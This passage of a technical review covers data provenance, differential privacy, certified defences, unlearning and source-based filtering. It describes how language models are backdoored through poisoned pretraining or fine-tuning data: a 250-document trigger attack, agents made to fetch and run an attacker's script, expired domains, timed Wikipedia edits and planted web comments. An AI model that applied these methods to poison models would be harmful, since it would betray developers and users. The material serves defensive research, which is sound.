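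For *k* examples, a nonzero *δ* also grows, by a factor of (*e*^(*kε*) − 1)/(*e*^*ε* − 1), according to *Tight Bounds for Differentially Private Anonymized Histograms* (2021). With 1,000 examples at *ε* = 0.01, the factor is about 2.2 million, so a *δ* of one in a million rises above 1 and the inequality holds trivially. If neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing an example, replacing one counts as two changes, as *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025) explains. For a provider who edits 1,000 examples, *ε* is then 20.

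Privacy guarantees for neural networks usually come from DP-SGD, a variant of stochastic gradient descent. The training program computes a gradient for each example in a batch, shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, and adds random noise to the sum. Google used DP-SGD to train VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a guarantee of *ε* ≤ 2 and *δ* ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

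Like Open-1B's windows, a sequence may hold several documents or only part of one. The pipeline can also sample a document up to seven times, and each repeat counts as a separate unit. By the group-privacy rule, a short document that appears in seven sequences has an *ε* of 14. For a provider whose text fills 13 sequences, or about 13,000 tokens, the *δ* term exceeds 1, so the rule gives no guarantee.

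A more specialised analysis might well give a better figure. Google's team also found no verbatim memorisation when it prompted the model with 50-token openings from about a million training samples. That is good evidence against copying, but an observer might still detect a provider from patterns across many documents. Even this sequence-level guarantee hurt performance considerably. VaultGemma scored 11% on the TriviaQA question set, compared with 40% for the similarly sized Gemma 3, though Gemma 3's newer training recipe probably explains part of the gap.

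### Making the user the unit

The obvious remedy is to redefine neighbouring datasets as those that differ by everything one user contributed. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) calls this user-level version the standard meaning of differential privacy. It adds that Facebook's dataset of shared web links protected only single actions. According to *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024), research on language models has mostly protected single text records.

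That protection can be very uneven. In the Enron emails that Chua and colleagues used, the median sender had two records in the training set and the most prolific had 5,049. If *ε* were 0.01 per record, the group-privacy rule would give an *ε* of 0.02 for the median sender and about 50 for the most prolific.

There are two main ways to train with a user-level guarantee:

- **Sampling examples.** The developer keeps at most *k* examples per user, runs ordinary DP-SGD, and adds enough extra noise to cover *k* examples at once.
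- **Sampling users.** At each step the program picks users at random, averages the gradients of several examples from each, and shortens the average. Each user then makes one limited contribution per step, however much data they have.

When developers sample examples, the general group-privacy formula greatly overstates the noise they need. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) calculated the exact user-level guarantee for DP-SGD. With *δ* held fixed, *ε* grew exponentially with the number of examples per user under the general formula, but nearly linearly under their method. They proved that no better bound is possible in general. Even with their method, a provider with many examples gets a weaker guarantee unless the developer adds more noise.

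Sampling users usually gave better models in the experiments. The gradients of a user's examples often point in different directions, so their average is shorter than the individual gradients. The developer can then cap its length at a smaller value and add less noise.

Both methods still lose a good deal of accuracy. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on the Enron emails by sampling users, with ten records per sender. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 18.6 without privacy, 29.9 at a user-level *ε* of 8, and 34.0 at an *ε* of 1. On book summaries, perplexity rose only from 24.1 to 27.4 at an *ε* of 1. Sampling examples can also discard much of the data, since a cap of ten would keep only 0.2% of the emails from the most prolific Enron sender.

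Results with a larger model are more encouraging. *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025) reports that fine-tuning with either method improved a 350-million-parameter model on two datasets. The exact privacy level of those runs is less certain, because the proof assumes independent random sampling but the training code shuffled the data. Charles and colleagues warn against quoting such figures for sensitive data.

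User-level privacy also depends on knowing who the users are. The book summaries came without authors' names, so Chua and colleagues protected each book instead. An author with ten books would count as ten units, and the group-privacy rule would apply again.

In theory, an algorithm by Asi and Liu can add less noise when most users' gradients are close together, but otherwise it gives no useful output. In Chua and colleagues' data, the gradients would have had to be roughly ten times closer for the method to help. Such differences between users were also a difficulty for the source-aware learning theorems.

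### Votes from separately trained models

A different approach gives a guarantee for one particular input, with no probabilities involved. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe a method with three steps:

1. A hash function assigns each example to one of *k* parts, using only the content of that example.
2. The developer trains a separate classifier on each part. Sorting the examples and fixing the random seed ensures that the same part always produces the same classifier.
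3. The classifiers vote on each new input, and the class with the most votes wins.

Adding or removing an example changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote. Suppose 100 classifiers look at a photograph, and 70 vote for "stop sign" and 30 for "speed limit". Each poisoned example can move one vote from "stop sign" to "speed limit", so 20 of them can produce a tie. The answer is therefore safe against 20 poisoned examples if ties go to "stop sign", or 19 if they go to "speed limit". If the attacker alters existing examples instead, the number is about half that, because each alteration removes one example and adds another, which can affect two parts.

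This certificate also covers backdoors, unlike the average-error bounds for source-aware learners. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that this coverage assumes the trigger alone would not fool a model trained on clean data.

A large certificate needs many parts, because it can never exceed *k*/2, but more parts leave each classifier with less data, which lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs, Levine and Feizi used 50 parts and got 70% accuracy. At least half of the test images were classified correctly and certified against nine insertions or deletions. With 250 parts, accuracy fell to 56%, and the number of changes certified for at least half of the images fell to five. Handwritten digits are much easier to classify. With 1,200 parts of about 50 images each, accuracy was 96%, and at least half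 of the test images were classified correctly and certified against 448 changes.

Suppose that one provider supplied 300 of the examples, and the hash spread them at random over 100 parts. The chance that a given part received none of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so the provider's examples reach about 95 parts on average. The certificate for a 70 to 30 vote doesn't apply, because it covers only 20 examples and the provider supplied 300. Counting affected parts instead of examples doesn't help, because a provider with influence over 95 votes could overturn that majority.

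Far fewer examples would be enough. About 22 random ones reach 20 parts on average, and an attacker who knows the hash can reach 21 parts with 21 examples. This would be easy with the hash Levine and Feizi used for images, which adds up the pixel values, so brightening one pixel by one step moves an image to the next part. The attack might still fail, since one bad example may not change a classifier trained on hundreds of good ones, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

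A better way of spreading examples across classifiers is unlikely to solve this. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the certificates by using each example in several classifiers, but the guarantee is still a number of poisoned examples. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, both methods are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence when they use the most data-efficient learner. If so, there is little room to extend a certificate from 20 examples to 300.

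### One vote per provider

A developer with reliable source labels can hash the provider's name instead of the content of each example. All of a provider's examples then go into the same part, and Levine and Feizi's proof applies to providers instead of examples. With a vote of 70 to 30, the guarantee covers up to 20 corrupted providers, or 19 with an unfavourable tie-break, however many examples each supplied. A provider that alters its existing data counts only once, because the altered examples stay in the same part.

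However, the parts cannot outnumber the providers. Ten providers allow at most ten votes, so the certificate can cover at most five providers. The parts would also differ in size. If a developer divided the Enron training emails into 100 parts by sender, the average part would hold about 2,400 emails, but the part containing the sender with the most emails would hold at least 5,049.

Each classifier would also learn from a narrower range of data. A classifier trained mostly on recipe sites will classify legal documents poorly, and when classifiers trained on clean parts disagree, the vote gap that the certificate depends on shrinks. Random assignment avoids this because every part resembles the whole dataset. I expect the narrower range to matter more than uneven part sizes for web text, where sites specialise, and less for a fleet of similar sensors.

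Concentrating doubtful data in a few parts can work in practice. Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, question the usual assumption that spreading poisoned examples evenly makes an ensemble more robust. They score each example for signs of poisoning and use the scores to decide which model trains on it. In their experiments this beat existing ensembles, provided that the training set was fairly robust to begin with. The tests covered only flipped labels in two-class problems with tabular data, and the method comes without a certificate. A developer could similarly use a provider's record to decide which model trains on its data.

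### Withdrawing a provider's data

Deletion raises the same problem. The surest way to remove an example's influence is to retrain the model without it, which takes a lot of computation. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) reduces that computation with a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). The developer divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions, for instance by a vote. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. The developer also divides each shard into slices, introduces them in order during training, and saves the model before each new slice. Retraining can then restart just before the slice with the deleted example.

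Differential privacy is no substitute for this, because it keeps each example's influence small but not zero. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that setting *ε* to zero would prevent the model from learning anything.

With 100 equal shards, deleting one example means retraining on about 1% of the data. Bourtoule and colleagues allow a user's data to be a set of examples, but their cost formulas count examples that fall into shards at random. If *K* deletions arrive together, the expected number of examples to retrain on is

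*N*(1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*K*) − *K*

where *N* is the size of the dataset and *S* the number of shards. For a provider with 300 examples in a dataset of 100,000, spread over 100 shards, this comes to about 94,800. Retraining from scratch would use 99,700. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than three deletions per shard, and 300 deletions over 100 shards is exactly that limit.

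If the developer had kept the provider's examples in one shard of 1,000 examples, it would need to retrain on only 700. Slicing would save little more if the provider's examples were scattered through the shard, because retraining restarts from the earliest affected slice.

Bourtoule and colleagues tested a related idea for cases where the developer can predict who is likely to withdraw. They put the examples most likely to be withdrawn into a few small shards. On a set of house-number photographs, accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 95.7% for equal shards. The drop was modest, but the task was easy. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs with 1,000 classes, ordinary sharding and slicing made retraining only 1.36 times faster for 39 deletions and lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points, even when an answer counted as right if it was among the model's top five.

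Starting from a model pretrained on public data reduced the loss considerably in a similar experiment. But SISA then covers only the later training, so it cannot remove a provider's data from the pretrained model.

### Copies and derived data

SISA guarantees that, after deletion, the models have exactly the same probability distribution as if the developer had never used the deleted examples. This guarantee applies only to the examples that the developer finds and deletes. The developer can use source labels to find whatever the provider delivered directly, but a copy from another site has that site's label and is probably in a different shard, so its influence remains.

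Hashes and MinHash signatures can find exact and near copies, but they can't be relied on to find translations, summaries or a language model's rewrites. For those, the developer needs a lineage record that links each derived text to its original. When datasets are built from other datasets, there are more steps to record, and the developer needs the record of every step to apply a deletion request to the final dataset.

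Lineage also matters for intermediate models. Bourtoule and colleagues considered training an extra model to weight the votes of the others. They decided against it because it improved accuracy only slightly and would need retraining if someone withdrew data it was trained on. The same reasoning applies to a quality filter trained on a provider's documents, and to a model that learned from them and then wrote training examples for its successor. Deleting the original documents does not change which data the filter already kept or the examples the model generated.

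### When the example is the right unit

Example-level privacy is sometimes enough. If each person supplies one example, as in a survey that everyone answers once, it is the same as user-level privacy. If each supplies a handful, the example-level guarantee is still useful, as the *ε* of 0.1 for ten examples shows. It also suits a secret that appears in only one record, such as a password in a single email. Hiding everything about the sender would require more noise without making the password much safer.

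Whether a guarantee against poisoning should count examples or providers depends on how the attacker gets in. A contractor who writes 5,000 answers is one provider with many examples, so only a count of providers gives a useful limit. Someone who slips one bad page into each of 21 honest sites has corrupted 21 examples and 21 providers, so counting by provider has no advantage. In that case, it is better to divide the data by hashing its content, because the parts are similar in size and each resembles the whole dataset.

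Certificates that count examples are also safer than those that count providers when source labels are unreliable. An attacker who opens 21 accounts (a Sybil attack) can defeat a certificate that covers 20 providers, but one that covers 20 examples still holds if the attacker can add only 20 examples, however many accounts they use.

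## Experiments on how little poisoned data is needed and where it can enter

A certificate that covers 20 poisoned examples is useful only if an attacker needs more than 20. The number needed depends on what real models learn from rare examples, which proofs cannot determine. Researchers have therefore poisoned their own models and looked for ways that poisoned data could enter other people's models.

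### A backdoor from 250 documents

The best-known experiment tested poisoning during pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns from general text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the project.

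The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard runs used about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens and the smallest on about 12 billion. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination three times.

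The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets, and the planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after it. Anthropic says the team chose gibberish partly because researchers can measure it in a freshly pretrained model. Models usually need further training before researchers can reliably measure other behaviours, such as writing insecure code.

The team scored the attack by comparing the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger on 300 prompts. A rise of 50 already meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while with 100 the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, yet the attack worked about equally well on both.

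In an experiment that took less compute, Souly and colleagues taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. But when a single batch held many poisoned examples, the model needed more of them in total, perhaps because it needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones it took to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct obey harmful requests after a trigger.

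The results are limited because gibberish is a nuisance rather than a serious harm, and 13 billion parameters is small for a language model today. The team did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive post-training, the later phase that turns a model into an assistant. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the German backdoor. The team also inserted the documents itself, so the experiment did not test how hard that would be for an outsider.

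### Why a count changes the threat model

Earlier work on pretraining often assumed that an attacker controls a fixed fraction of the dataset, such as 0.1%. For the largest model here, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the size that Souly and colleagues used, which is about 600 times what the attack needed. If the attacker needs a fixed count, a bigger dataset is more exposed, because it has more places where 250 documents could get in. A developer who assumes a fixed fraction would conclude the opposite, since the same fraction of a bigger dataset takes more work to write.

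The finding is compatible with the theoretical limits for a corrupted fraction of the data, because those limits concern average error, not backdoors. But it is a problem for voting defences, because certifying against 250 inserted documents would require at least 500 separately trained models.

Some effects of poisoning do depend on the fraction of the data that is poisoned. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) examines the harm poisoning does to a model's general ability to predict clean text. If *ε* is the poisoned fraction, the relative rise in perplexity is roughly *Cε*^*a*, where *C* is a constant and the exponent *a* varies with the model and the stage of training. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on data that made it favour Catholicism and found that 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among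 10,000, which is 40% in both cases.

A plausible explanation is that clean documents almost never contain a rare trigger, so adding more of them does little to correct what the model has learned about it. A general preference, or general skill at predicting text, depends on all the data, so clean examples can dilute the poison. If this is right, threat models need to specify the number of poisoned documents for backdoors and the poisoned fraction of the data for broader changes. Nobody has yet tested both kinds of attack in the same training setup.

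More harmful backdoors may also need more data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn them into agents that issue commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned and a certain kind of file path as the trigger, the largest agent did this at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. The rate fell to 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string. These results show that pretraining backdoors can survive clean post-training, which Souly and colleagues had left open.

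That 0.1% amounted to about 500,000 documents. With only 2,500, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts, and with 50,000 it worked on 0.8%. Each rate comes from a single run, and Hu and colleagues attribute the higher rate with fewer documents to noise. They kept the dataset at 100 billion tokens throughout, so their results can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the data. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so capability testing would not have revealed the backdoor. Hu and colleagues conclude that the provenance of pretraining data should be part of an agent's security model.

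### One domain or 250 domains

Souly and colleagues pooled the poisoned documents with the rest of the data, so their models would have learned the same backdoor whether the 250 documents came from one domain or from 250. The two cases are very different for a developer who keeps source labels. The table compares them for a hypothetical crawl of a million domains.

| | 250 documents from one domain | One document from each of 250 domains |
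|---|---|---|
| Attacker's share of domains | 0.0001% | 0.025% |
| Poisoned documents left after a cap of ten per domain | 10 | 250 |
| Poisoned documents removed by deleting the domain of one known bad page | 250 | 1 |
| Votes affected if each domain's data goes to a single model | 1 | Up to 250 |

A per-domain cap would leave the single domain with far fewer than the 100 documents that failed in the experiment. The cap would have to limit tokens as well as documents because, as Anthropic points out, an attacker who is sure of getting one page in could make that page bigger. Caps and deletions by domain do almost nothing against an attack spread across 250 domains. The developer would need to know something that links the domains, such as a shared owner.

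An attacker may be able to poison training data without owning a website. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comments posted automatically on other people's websites. They scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl snapshot and found comment sections on 3.4%. To avoid harming real sites, they added test comments to stored copies of the pages and ran them through the filters of Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those were on pages that passed every filter. Multiplying the three percentages gives a chance of about 0.13% that a comment attempted on a random page ends up in the training data. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents.

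The true number could be much higher, because some pages with comments may not accept them from strangers, and because the figure of 250 comes from documents that averaged 1,680 tokens, while the test comments averaged 37.5 words. In separate training runs, Graf and colleagues shifted models' preferences with poisoned text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Instruction tuning on clean data then removed much of the effect, especially in larger models. About 40% of the effect remained at 65 million parameters and under 15% at 709 million. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable in their experiments, so it is unclear whether scale helps the attacker in general.

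If the poison is in a comment, a record of only the page address would identify the honest site that hosted it, and deleting that site's pages would punish the site for text a visitor wrote. A crawler could trace the poison to its source only if it marked which parts of a page came from visitors and, where the site shows it, from which account.

### Expired domains and edits before a snapshot

By 2023, researchers had found two ways to get data into specific datasets with near certainty. The first applies to image datasets that contain only web addresses and captions, so each user has to download the images. The list stays the same, but the owner of a domain can change what its addresses return, and anyone can buy a domain after it expires. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01%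 of LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M, two large image datasets. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains listed in each of ten datasets, returned an error message to every image request, and logged who made it. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In an offline test, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, and trained a model on the result. The attack changed the model's label for a chosen image 60% of the time. They also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already poisoned them this way and found none.

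The second method uses Wikipedia's regular snapshots, which many developers train on. The snapshot program copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate when it would reach a given article and edit the article just before. Even if a volunteer reverted the edit minutes later, the snapshot would keep it. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but estimated from past edit records that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles this way. The median for other languages was 8.2%. They expected account bans and limits on editing speed to keep real attacks well below these figures.

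To protect the image lists, they propose that the maintainer publish a hash of each image alongside its address, and that the download program discard any image that doesn't match. This would block swapped images, but also images that the site has resized or saved in another format. Of the 3.3 million images in a collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the images still available, although the team had found no malicious changes in that collection. Perceptual hashes, which stay the same when an image changes slightly, would keep more of them, but an attacker can construct a poisoned image that matches the original's perceptual hash.

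Web pages that their owners regularly update have the same difficulty, because a hash shows that a page has changed but not whether the change is harmful. A hash would not have helped with Wikipedia either, because the snapshot faithfully copies a vandalised article. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order, or delaying a snapshot's release so that trusted editors can correct it. They estimated that allowing one day for corrections instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

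The disclosure led six datasets, including LAION-400M, to publish image hashes, which the most popular download program can check. But three large collections released after the first version of the paper came without hashes. Text collections such as FineWeb avoid the problem with expired domains because they distribute the text itself. A domain's new owner can't alter a page that Common Crawl has already copied, but can poison the next crawl.

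### Traits that pass through generated data

Developers also train on text written by other models, and this text can carry a trait that no reader would notice. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. In the version that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes, researchers told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers, which contained no mention of cats. The student sometimes chose cats when asked about its favourite animal.

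Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the student and teacher having the same starting weights. In a simplified version of their argument, acquiring the trait moves the teacher's weights from their starting point by a small vector *v*. On any input, this changes the teacher's output by about *Jv*, where the matrix *J* describes how sensitive the output is to each weight. A student with the same starting weights has the same *J*. If it takes one small training step to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's output, its weights move by *ηJ*ᵀ*Jv*, where *η* is the step size. The dot product of this movement with *v* is *η*|*Jv*|², which is never negative, so the student doesn't move away from the trait, and usually moves towards it, whatever the input is about. The argument fails for a student with different starting weights because its *J* is different.

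According to *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student model got better at counting letters after training on a teacher's answers to unrelated instructions when both were the same Qwen model. A student built on Nemotron, a different base model, scored 9.5%, about the same as its control at 9.3%.

However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the shared starting point is not strictly necessary. They trained small models from the Pythia and OLMo families on numbers generated by teacher models with a favourite animal. The table gives the share of runs in which a student's preference exceeded every control student's and, for those runs, the median gain in the probability of naming the animal.

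| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared base model makes the effect much stronger and more reliable, at least for number sequences. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required so much training that the student became worse at ordinary language. Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they updated all of a model's weights. This is evidence against the claim that it is an artefact of LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

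Ordinary text can carry a trait between model families more easily. Draganov and colleagues had Google's Gemma-3 answer everyday instructions briefly while favouring a chosen person, country or religion, then removed every answer that seemed related to it. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 still acquired the preference when fine-tuned on the remaining answers. A judge model that knew both the method and the target flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers. When another model paraphrased all the answers, GPT-4.1 still named Catholicism as its favourite on 44% of questions, down from 64%. The entire fine-tuning set in these main experiments came from the biased teacher, an assumption that favours the attacker.

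A developer who reads such data, or checks its hash and signature, will find nothing wrong with it. The clearest warning available before training would come from a record of which model generated the data. The developer could then check whether the teacher and student have the same base model, and examine the teacher for unwanted traits. The teacher's name alone is not enough, because in several of these experiments the teacher was an ordinary model given an unusual instruction. The record would also need to include the base model, any fine-tuning and the full prompt, and a dishonest provider could falsify all three.

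Researchers are also developing statistical tests for hidden traits in data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes several, along with a defence by Narang and colleagues for developers who have several datasets for the same task. The defence uses consensus among the datasets to keep a hidden trait out of the final output, but doesn't stop a model from learning the trait from any one dataset. Like the source-aware filters, it works only if the developer has kept the datasets separate and most of them are clean.

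## Experiments on filtering training data by source

A developer who has kept source labels can test a provider by training one model with the provider's data and one without it. If accuracy is higher without the data, the developer drops the provider. In experiments on small classifiers, this usually helped but sometimes did harm. The method developed from an older defence that tests one example at a time.

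### Testing one email at a time

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from its users' mail. Their attacker sends emails that contain a whole dictionary. SpamBayes trains on them as spam, learns that ordinary words are signs of spam, and starts to block legitimate mail. When the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages, the best practical version of the attack made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate messages.

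Their defence, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), tests each new email before the filter trains on it:

1. Draw 20 emails for training and 50 for validation from the existing pool.
2. Train one filter on the 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the new one.
3. Compare their mistakes on the 50 validation emails.
4. Repeat with five different draws, and reject the new email if it does significant harm on average.

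Training on each dictionary email reduced the filter's correct classifications of legitimate mail by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced them by at most 4.4. A threshold between the two caught every attack email in the experiment and rejected none of the 120 ordinary ones. But RONI failed against a focused attack, in which the attacker fills emails with words from one expected message, such as a rival company's bid. RONI doesn't detect this attack because it harms a future email that isn't in the validation set.

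Later tests of RONI had worse results. In the regression experiments of *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), RONI raised the error by 18.11% compared with no defence. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) found that RONI missed most poisoned examples that each had a small effect, even when it took the attacker's target into account. An attacker can therefore get past it by using many weak examples instead of a few strong ones.

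### Testing one source at a time

Many weak examples from the same device may have a large effect together. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues at IBM used this in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017) to build what they believed was the first poisoning defence that filters data by provenance. They reasoned that an attacker can usually compromise some sensors or accounts but not all of them, so poison tends to come from a few sources.

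Their first version needs a set of trusted examples, which the developer might get by checking some data by hand. For each source, the developer trains one model on all the untrusted data and another on the same data without that source, then compares their accuracy on the trusted set. If the second model is more accurate, the developer permanently removes the source before moving on to the next. With 1,000 examples from ten devices, this takes ten comparisons, whereas RONI takes 1,000.

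The second version works without trusted data. The developer puts a random half of each source's examples into a training set and the other half into an evaluation set. To test a source, the developer removes its examples from both sets, trains models with and without its training half, and compares them on what remains of the evaluation set. (The paper's pseudocode has a slip in its last step. Taken literally, it deletes everyone else's evaluation data and keeps the flagged source's.)

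A small simulation in the paper shows why a compromised source's data must also be removed from the evaluation set. It starts with 200 clean points, each a number *x* with a label of 0 or 1. The values of *x* come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 10, and the label is 1 with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)), so the best rule predicts 1 whenever *x* is above zero. The compromised source adds 10 points at *x* = 10 and 20 points at *x* = 1, all labeled 0. The paper gives the total as 240 points, although these counts add up to 230. Half of the points are used for training and half for evaluation.

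The poison moves the boundary that the model learns to 2.84. Removing the source from the training data moves it back to −0.20, close to the true value. The measured accuracy depends on whose points are in the evaluation set:

| Evaluation set | Trained with the poison | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Includes the attacker's points | 82% | 78% |
| Excludes the attacker's points | 82% | 93% |

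Accuracy seems to fall after the repair because the evaluation includes the attacker's points at *x* = 1. These points lie below the poisoned model's boundary, so that model predicts 0, which matches the attacker's false label. The repaired model predicts 1, which the evaluation counts as a mistake. If the evaluation excludes the attacker's points, the repair raises accuracy by 11 percentage points. A developer can exclude them only if a source label links them to the attacker's training points, so this test is impossible on pooled data.

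### Results with simulated devices

In the main experiments, Baracaldo and colleagues simulated devices that each supplied the same number of examples. Compromised devices sent only poisoned examples, made by flipping an example's label and moving the example towards the other class. The model was a support vector machine, which separates two classes with a boundary. The table gives its accuracy with no defence, with an improved RONI that calibrates its threshold, with source filtering, and with every poisoned example removed.

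| Examples per device | Devices compromised | No defence | Calibrated RONI | Source filtering | Perfect detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 68.4% | 73.5% | 80.2% | 87.3% |
| 10 | 20% | 50.1% | 50.6% | 75.4% | 90.5% |
| 10 | 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 67.0% | 84.6% |
| 50 | 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 50 | 20% | 62.1% | 65.9% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
| 50 | 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 92.5% |

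With 10 examples per device and 20% of devices compromised, the undefended model was no better than guessing, and RONI hardly helped. Source filtering recovered more than half of the lost accuracy. But with 50 examples per device and 10% compromised, source filtering did worse than no defence. The method drops a source if doing so improves accuracy even slightly, so it can drop an honest device by chance, and each such mistake removes 50 good examples instead of 10. Baracaldo and colleagues also warn about these false alarms.

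The paper's text and table give different results for heavier attacks. According to the text, neither defence improves accuracy once half or more of the devices are compromised, yet in the table source filtering gains 17 to 33 points at exactly half. The text describes a test with 100 examples per device, which the table omits, so both could be right. But IBM's patent application on the method, *Detecting And Mitigating Poison Attacks Using Data Provenance* (Baracaldo-Angel, Chen and colleagues, 2020), also describes a test with 100 examples per device and claims improvement with up to 70% poison. Oddly, in the table's results for 50 examples per device, filtering worked better when half of the devices were compromised than when a fifth were. I would put little weight on any single row of the table.

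The amount of trusted data that source filtering needs is a more serious weakness. In a test with about 1,000 training examples, it needed 120 trusted examples to do better than no defence and 280 to come close to perfect detection. In a second test, on handwritten digits, it came close with 150 trusted examples, which is more than the 120 examples in the whole training set. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) points out that a developer with that much trusted data may be able to train on it alone. Baracaldo and colleagues did not report how well such a model would have done.

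The version without trusted data has had less testing. In the patent application, it improved the final model when less than 25% of the data was poisoned.

### Weighting sources by their distance from trusted data

Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, did compare their method with training on trusted data alone. Instead of keeping or dropping each source, they give it a weight. They first measure its discrepancy *d* from a small trusted set, the same distance that Konstantinov and colleagues' filter measures between pairs of sources. They then choose weights *w* that add up to 1 and minimise

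Σ *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ + *λ*√(Σ *w*ᵢ²/*m*ᵢ)

where *m*ᵢ is the number of examples from source *i*. The first term favours sources that resemble the trusted set. The second favours spreading the weight over many examples. For ten sources with 100 examples each, it is 0.1*λ* if one source gets all the weight and about 0.03*λ* if they share it equally.

*λ* sets the balance, and the developer chooses it by testing on the trusted data. A very large *λ* gives the same result as pooling everything. As *λ* approaches zero, all the weight goes to the closest source, which is the trusted set itself if the developer includes it as a source.

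The method compares each source only with the trusted set, so it doesn't need an honest majority. For a thousand sources and two classes, measuring the distances takes about 2,000 training runs, while measuring the distance between every pair of sources would take about a million. Each run uses only one source and the trusted set.

In one experiment, a learner had to tell positive from negative reviews of each of 957 Amazon products. For each product, it had 100 trusted reviews and 100 reviews of every other product. Its average error was 28.9%, compared with 30.1% for training on the trusted reviews alone and 31.2% for training on all the reviews pooled. The gain was small, and the other products' reviews were less relevant rather than malicious.

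A larger experiment used animal photographs split into 60 groups of 500, one of them trusted. Konstantinov and Lampert corrupted up to 59 of the other groups in six ways, such as shuffling the labels or blurring the images, and trained classifiers for 85 attributes, giving 510 combinations of corruption type and attribute. With 30 groups corrupted, their method was clearly better than pooling all the data in 370 combinations and clearly better than using the trusted group alone in 487. With 50 corrupted, it was clearly better in 468 and 442 combinations, respectively. It was never clearly worse than either alternative.

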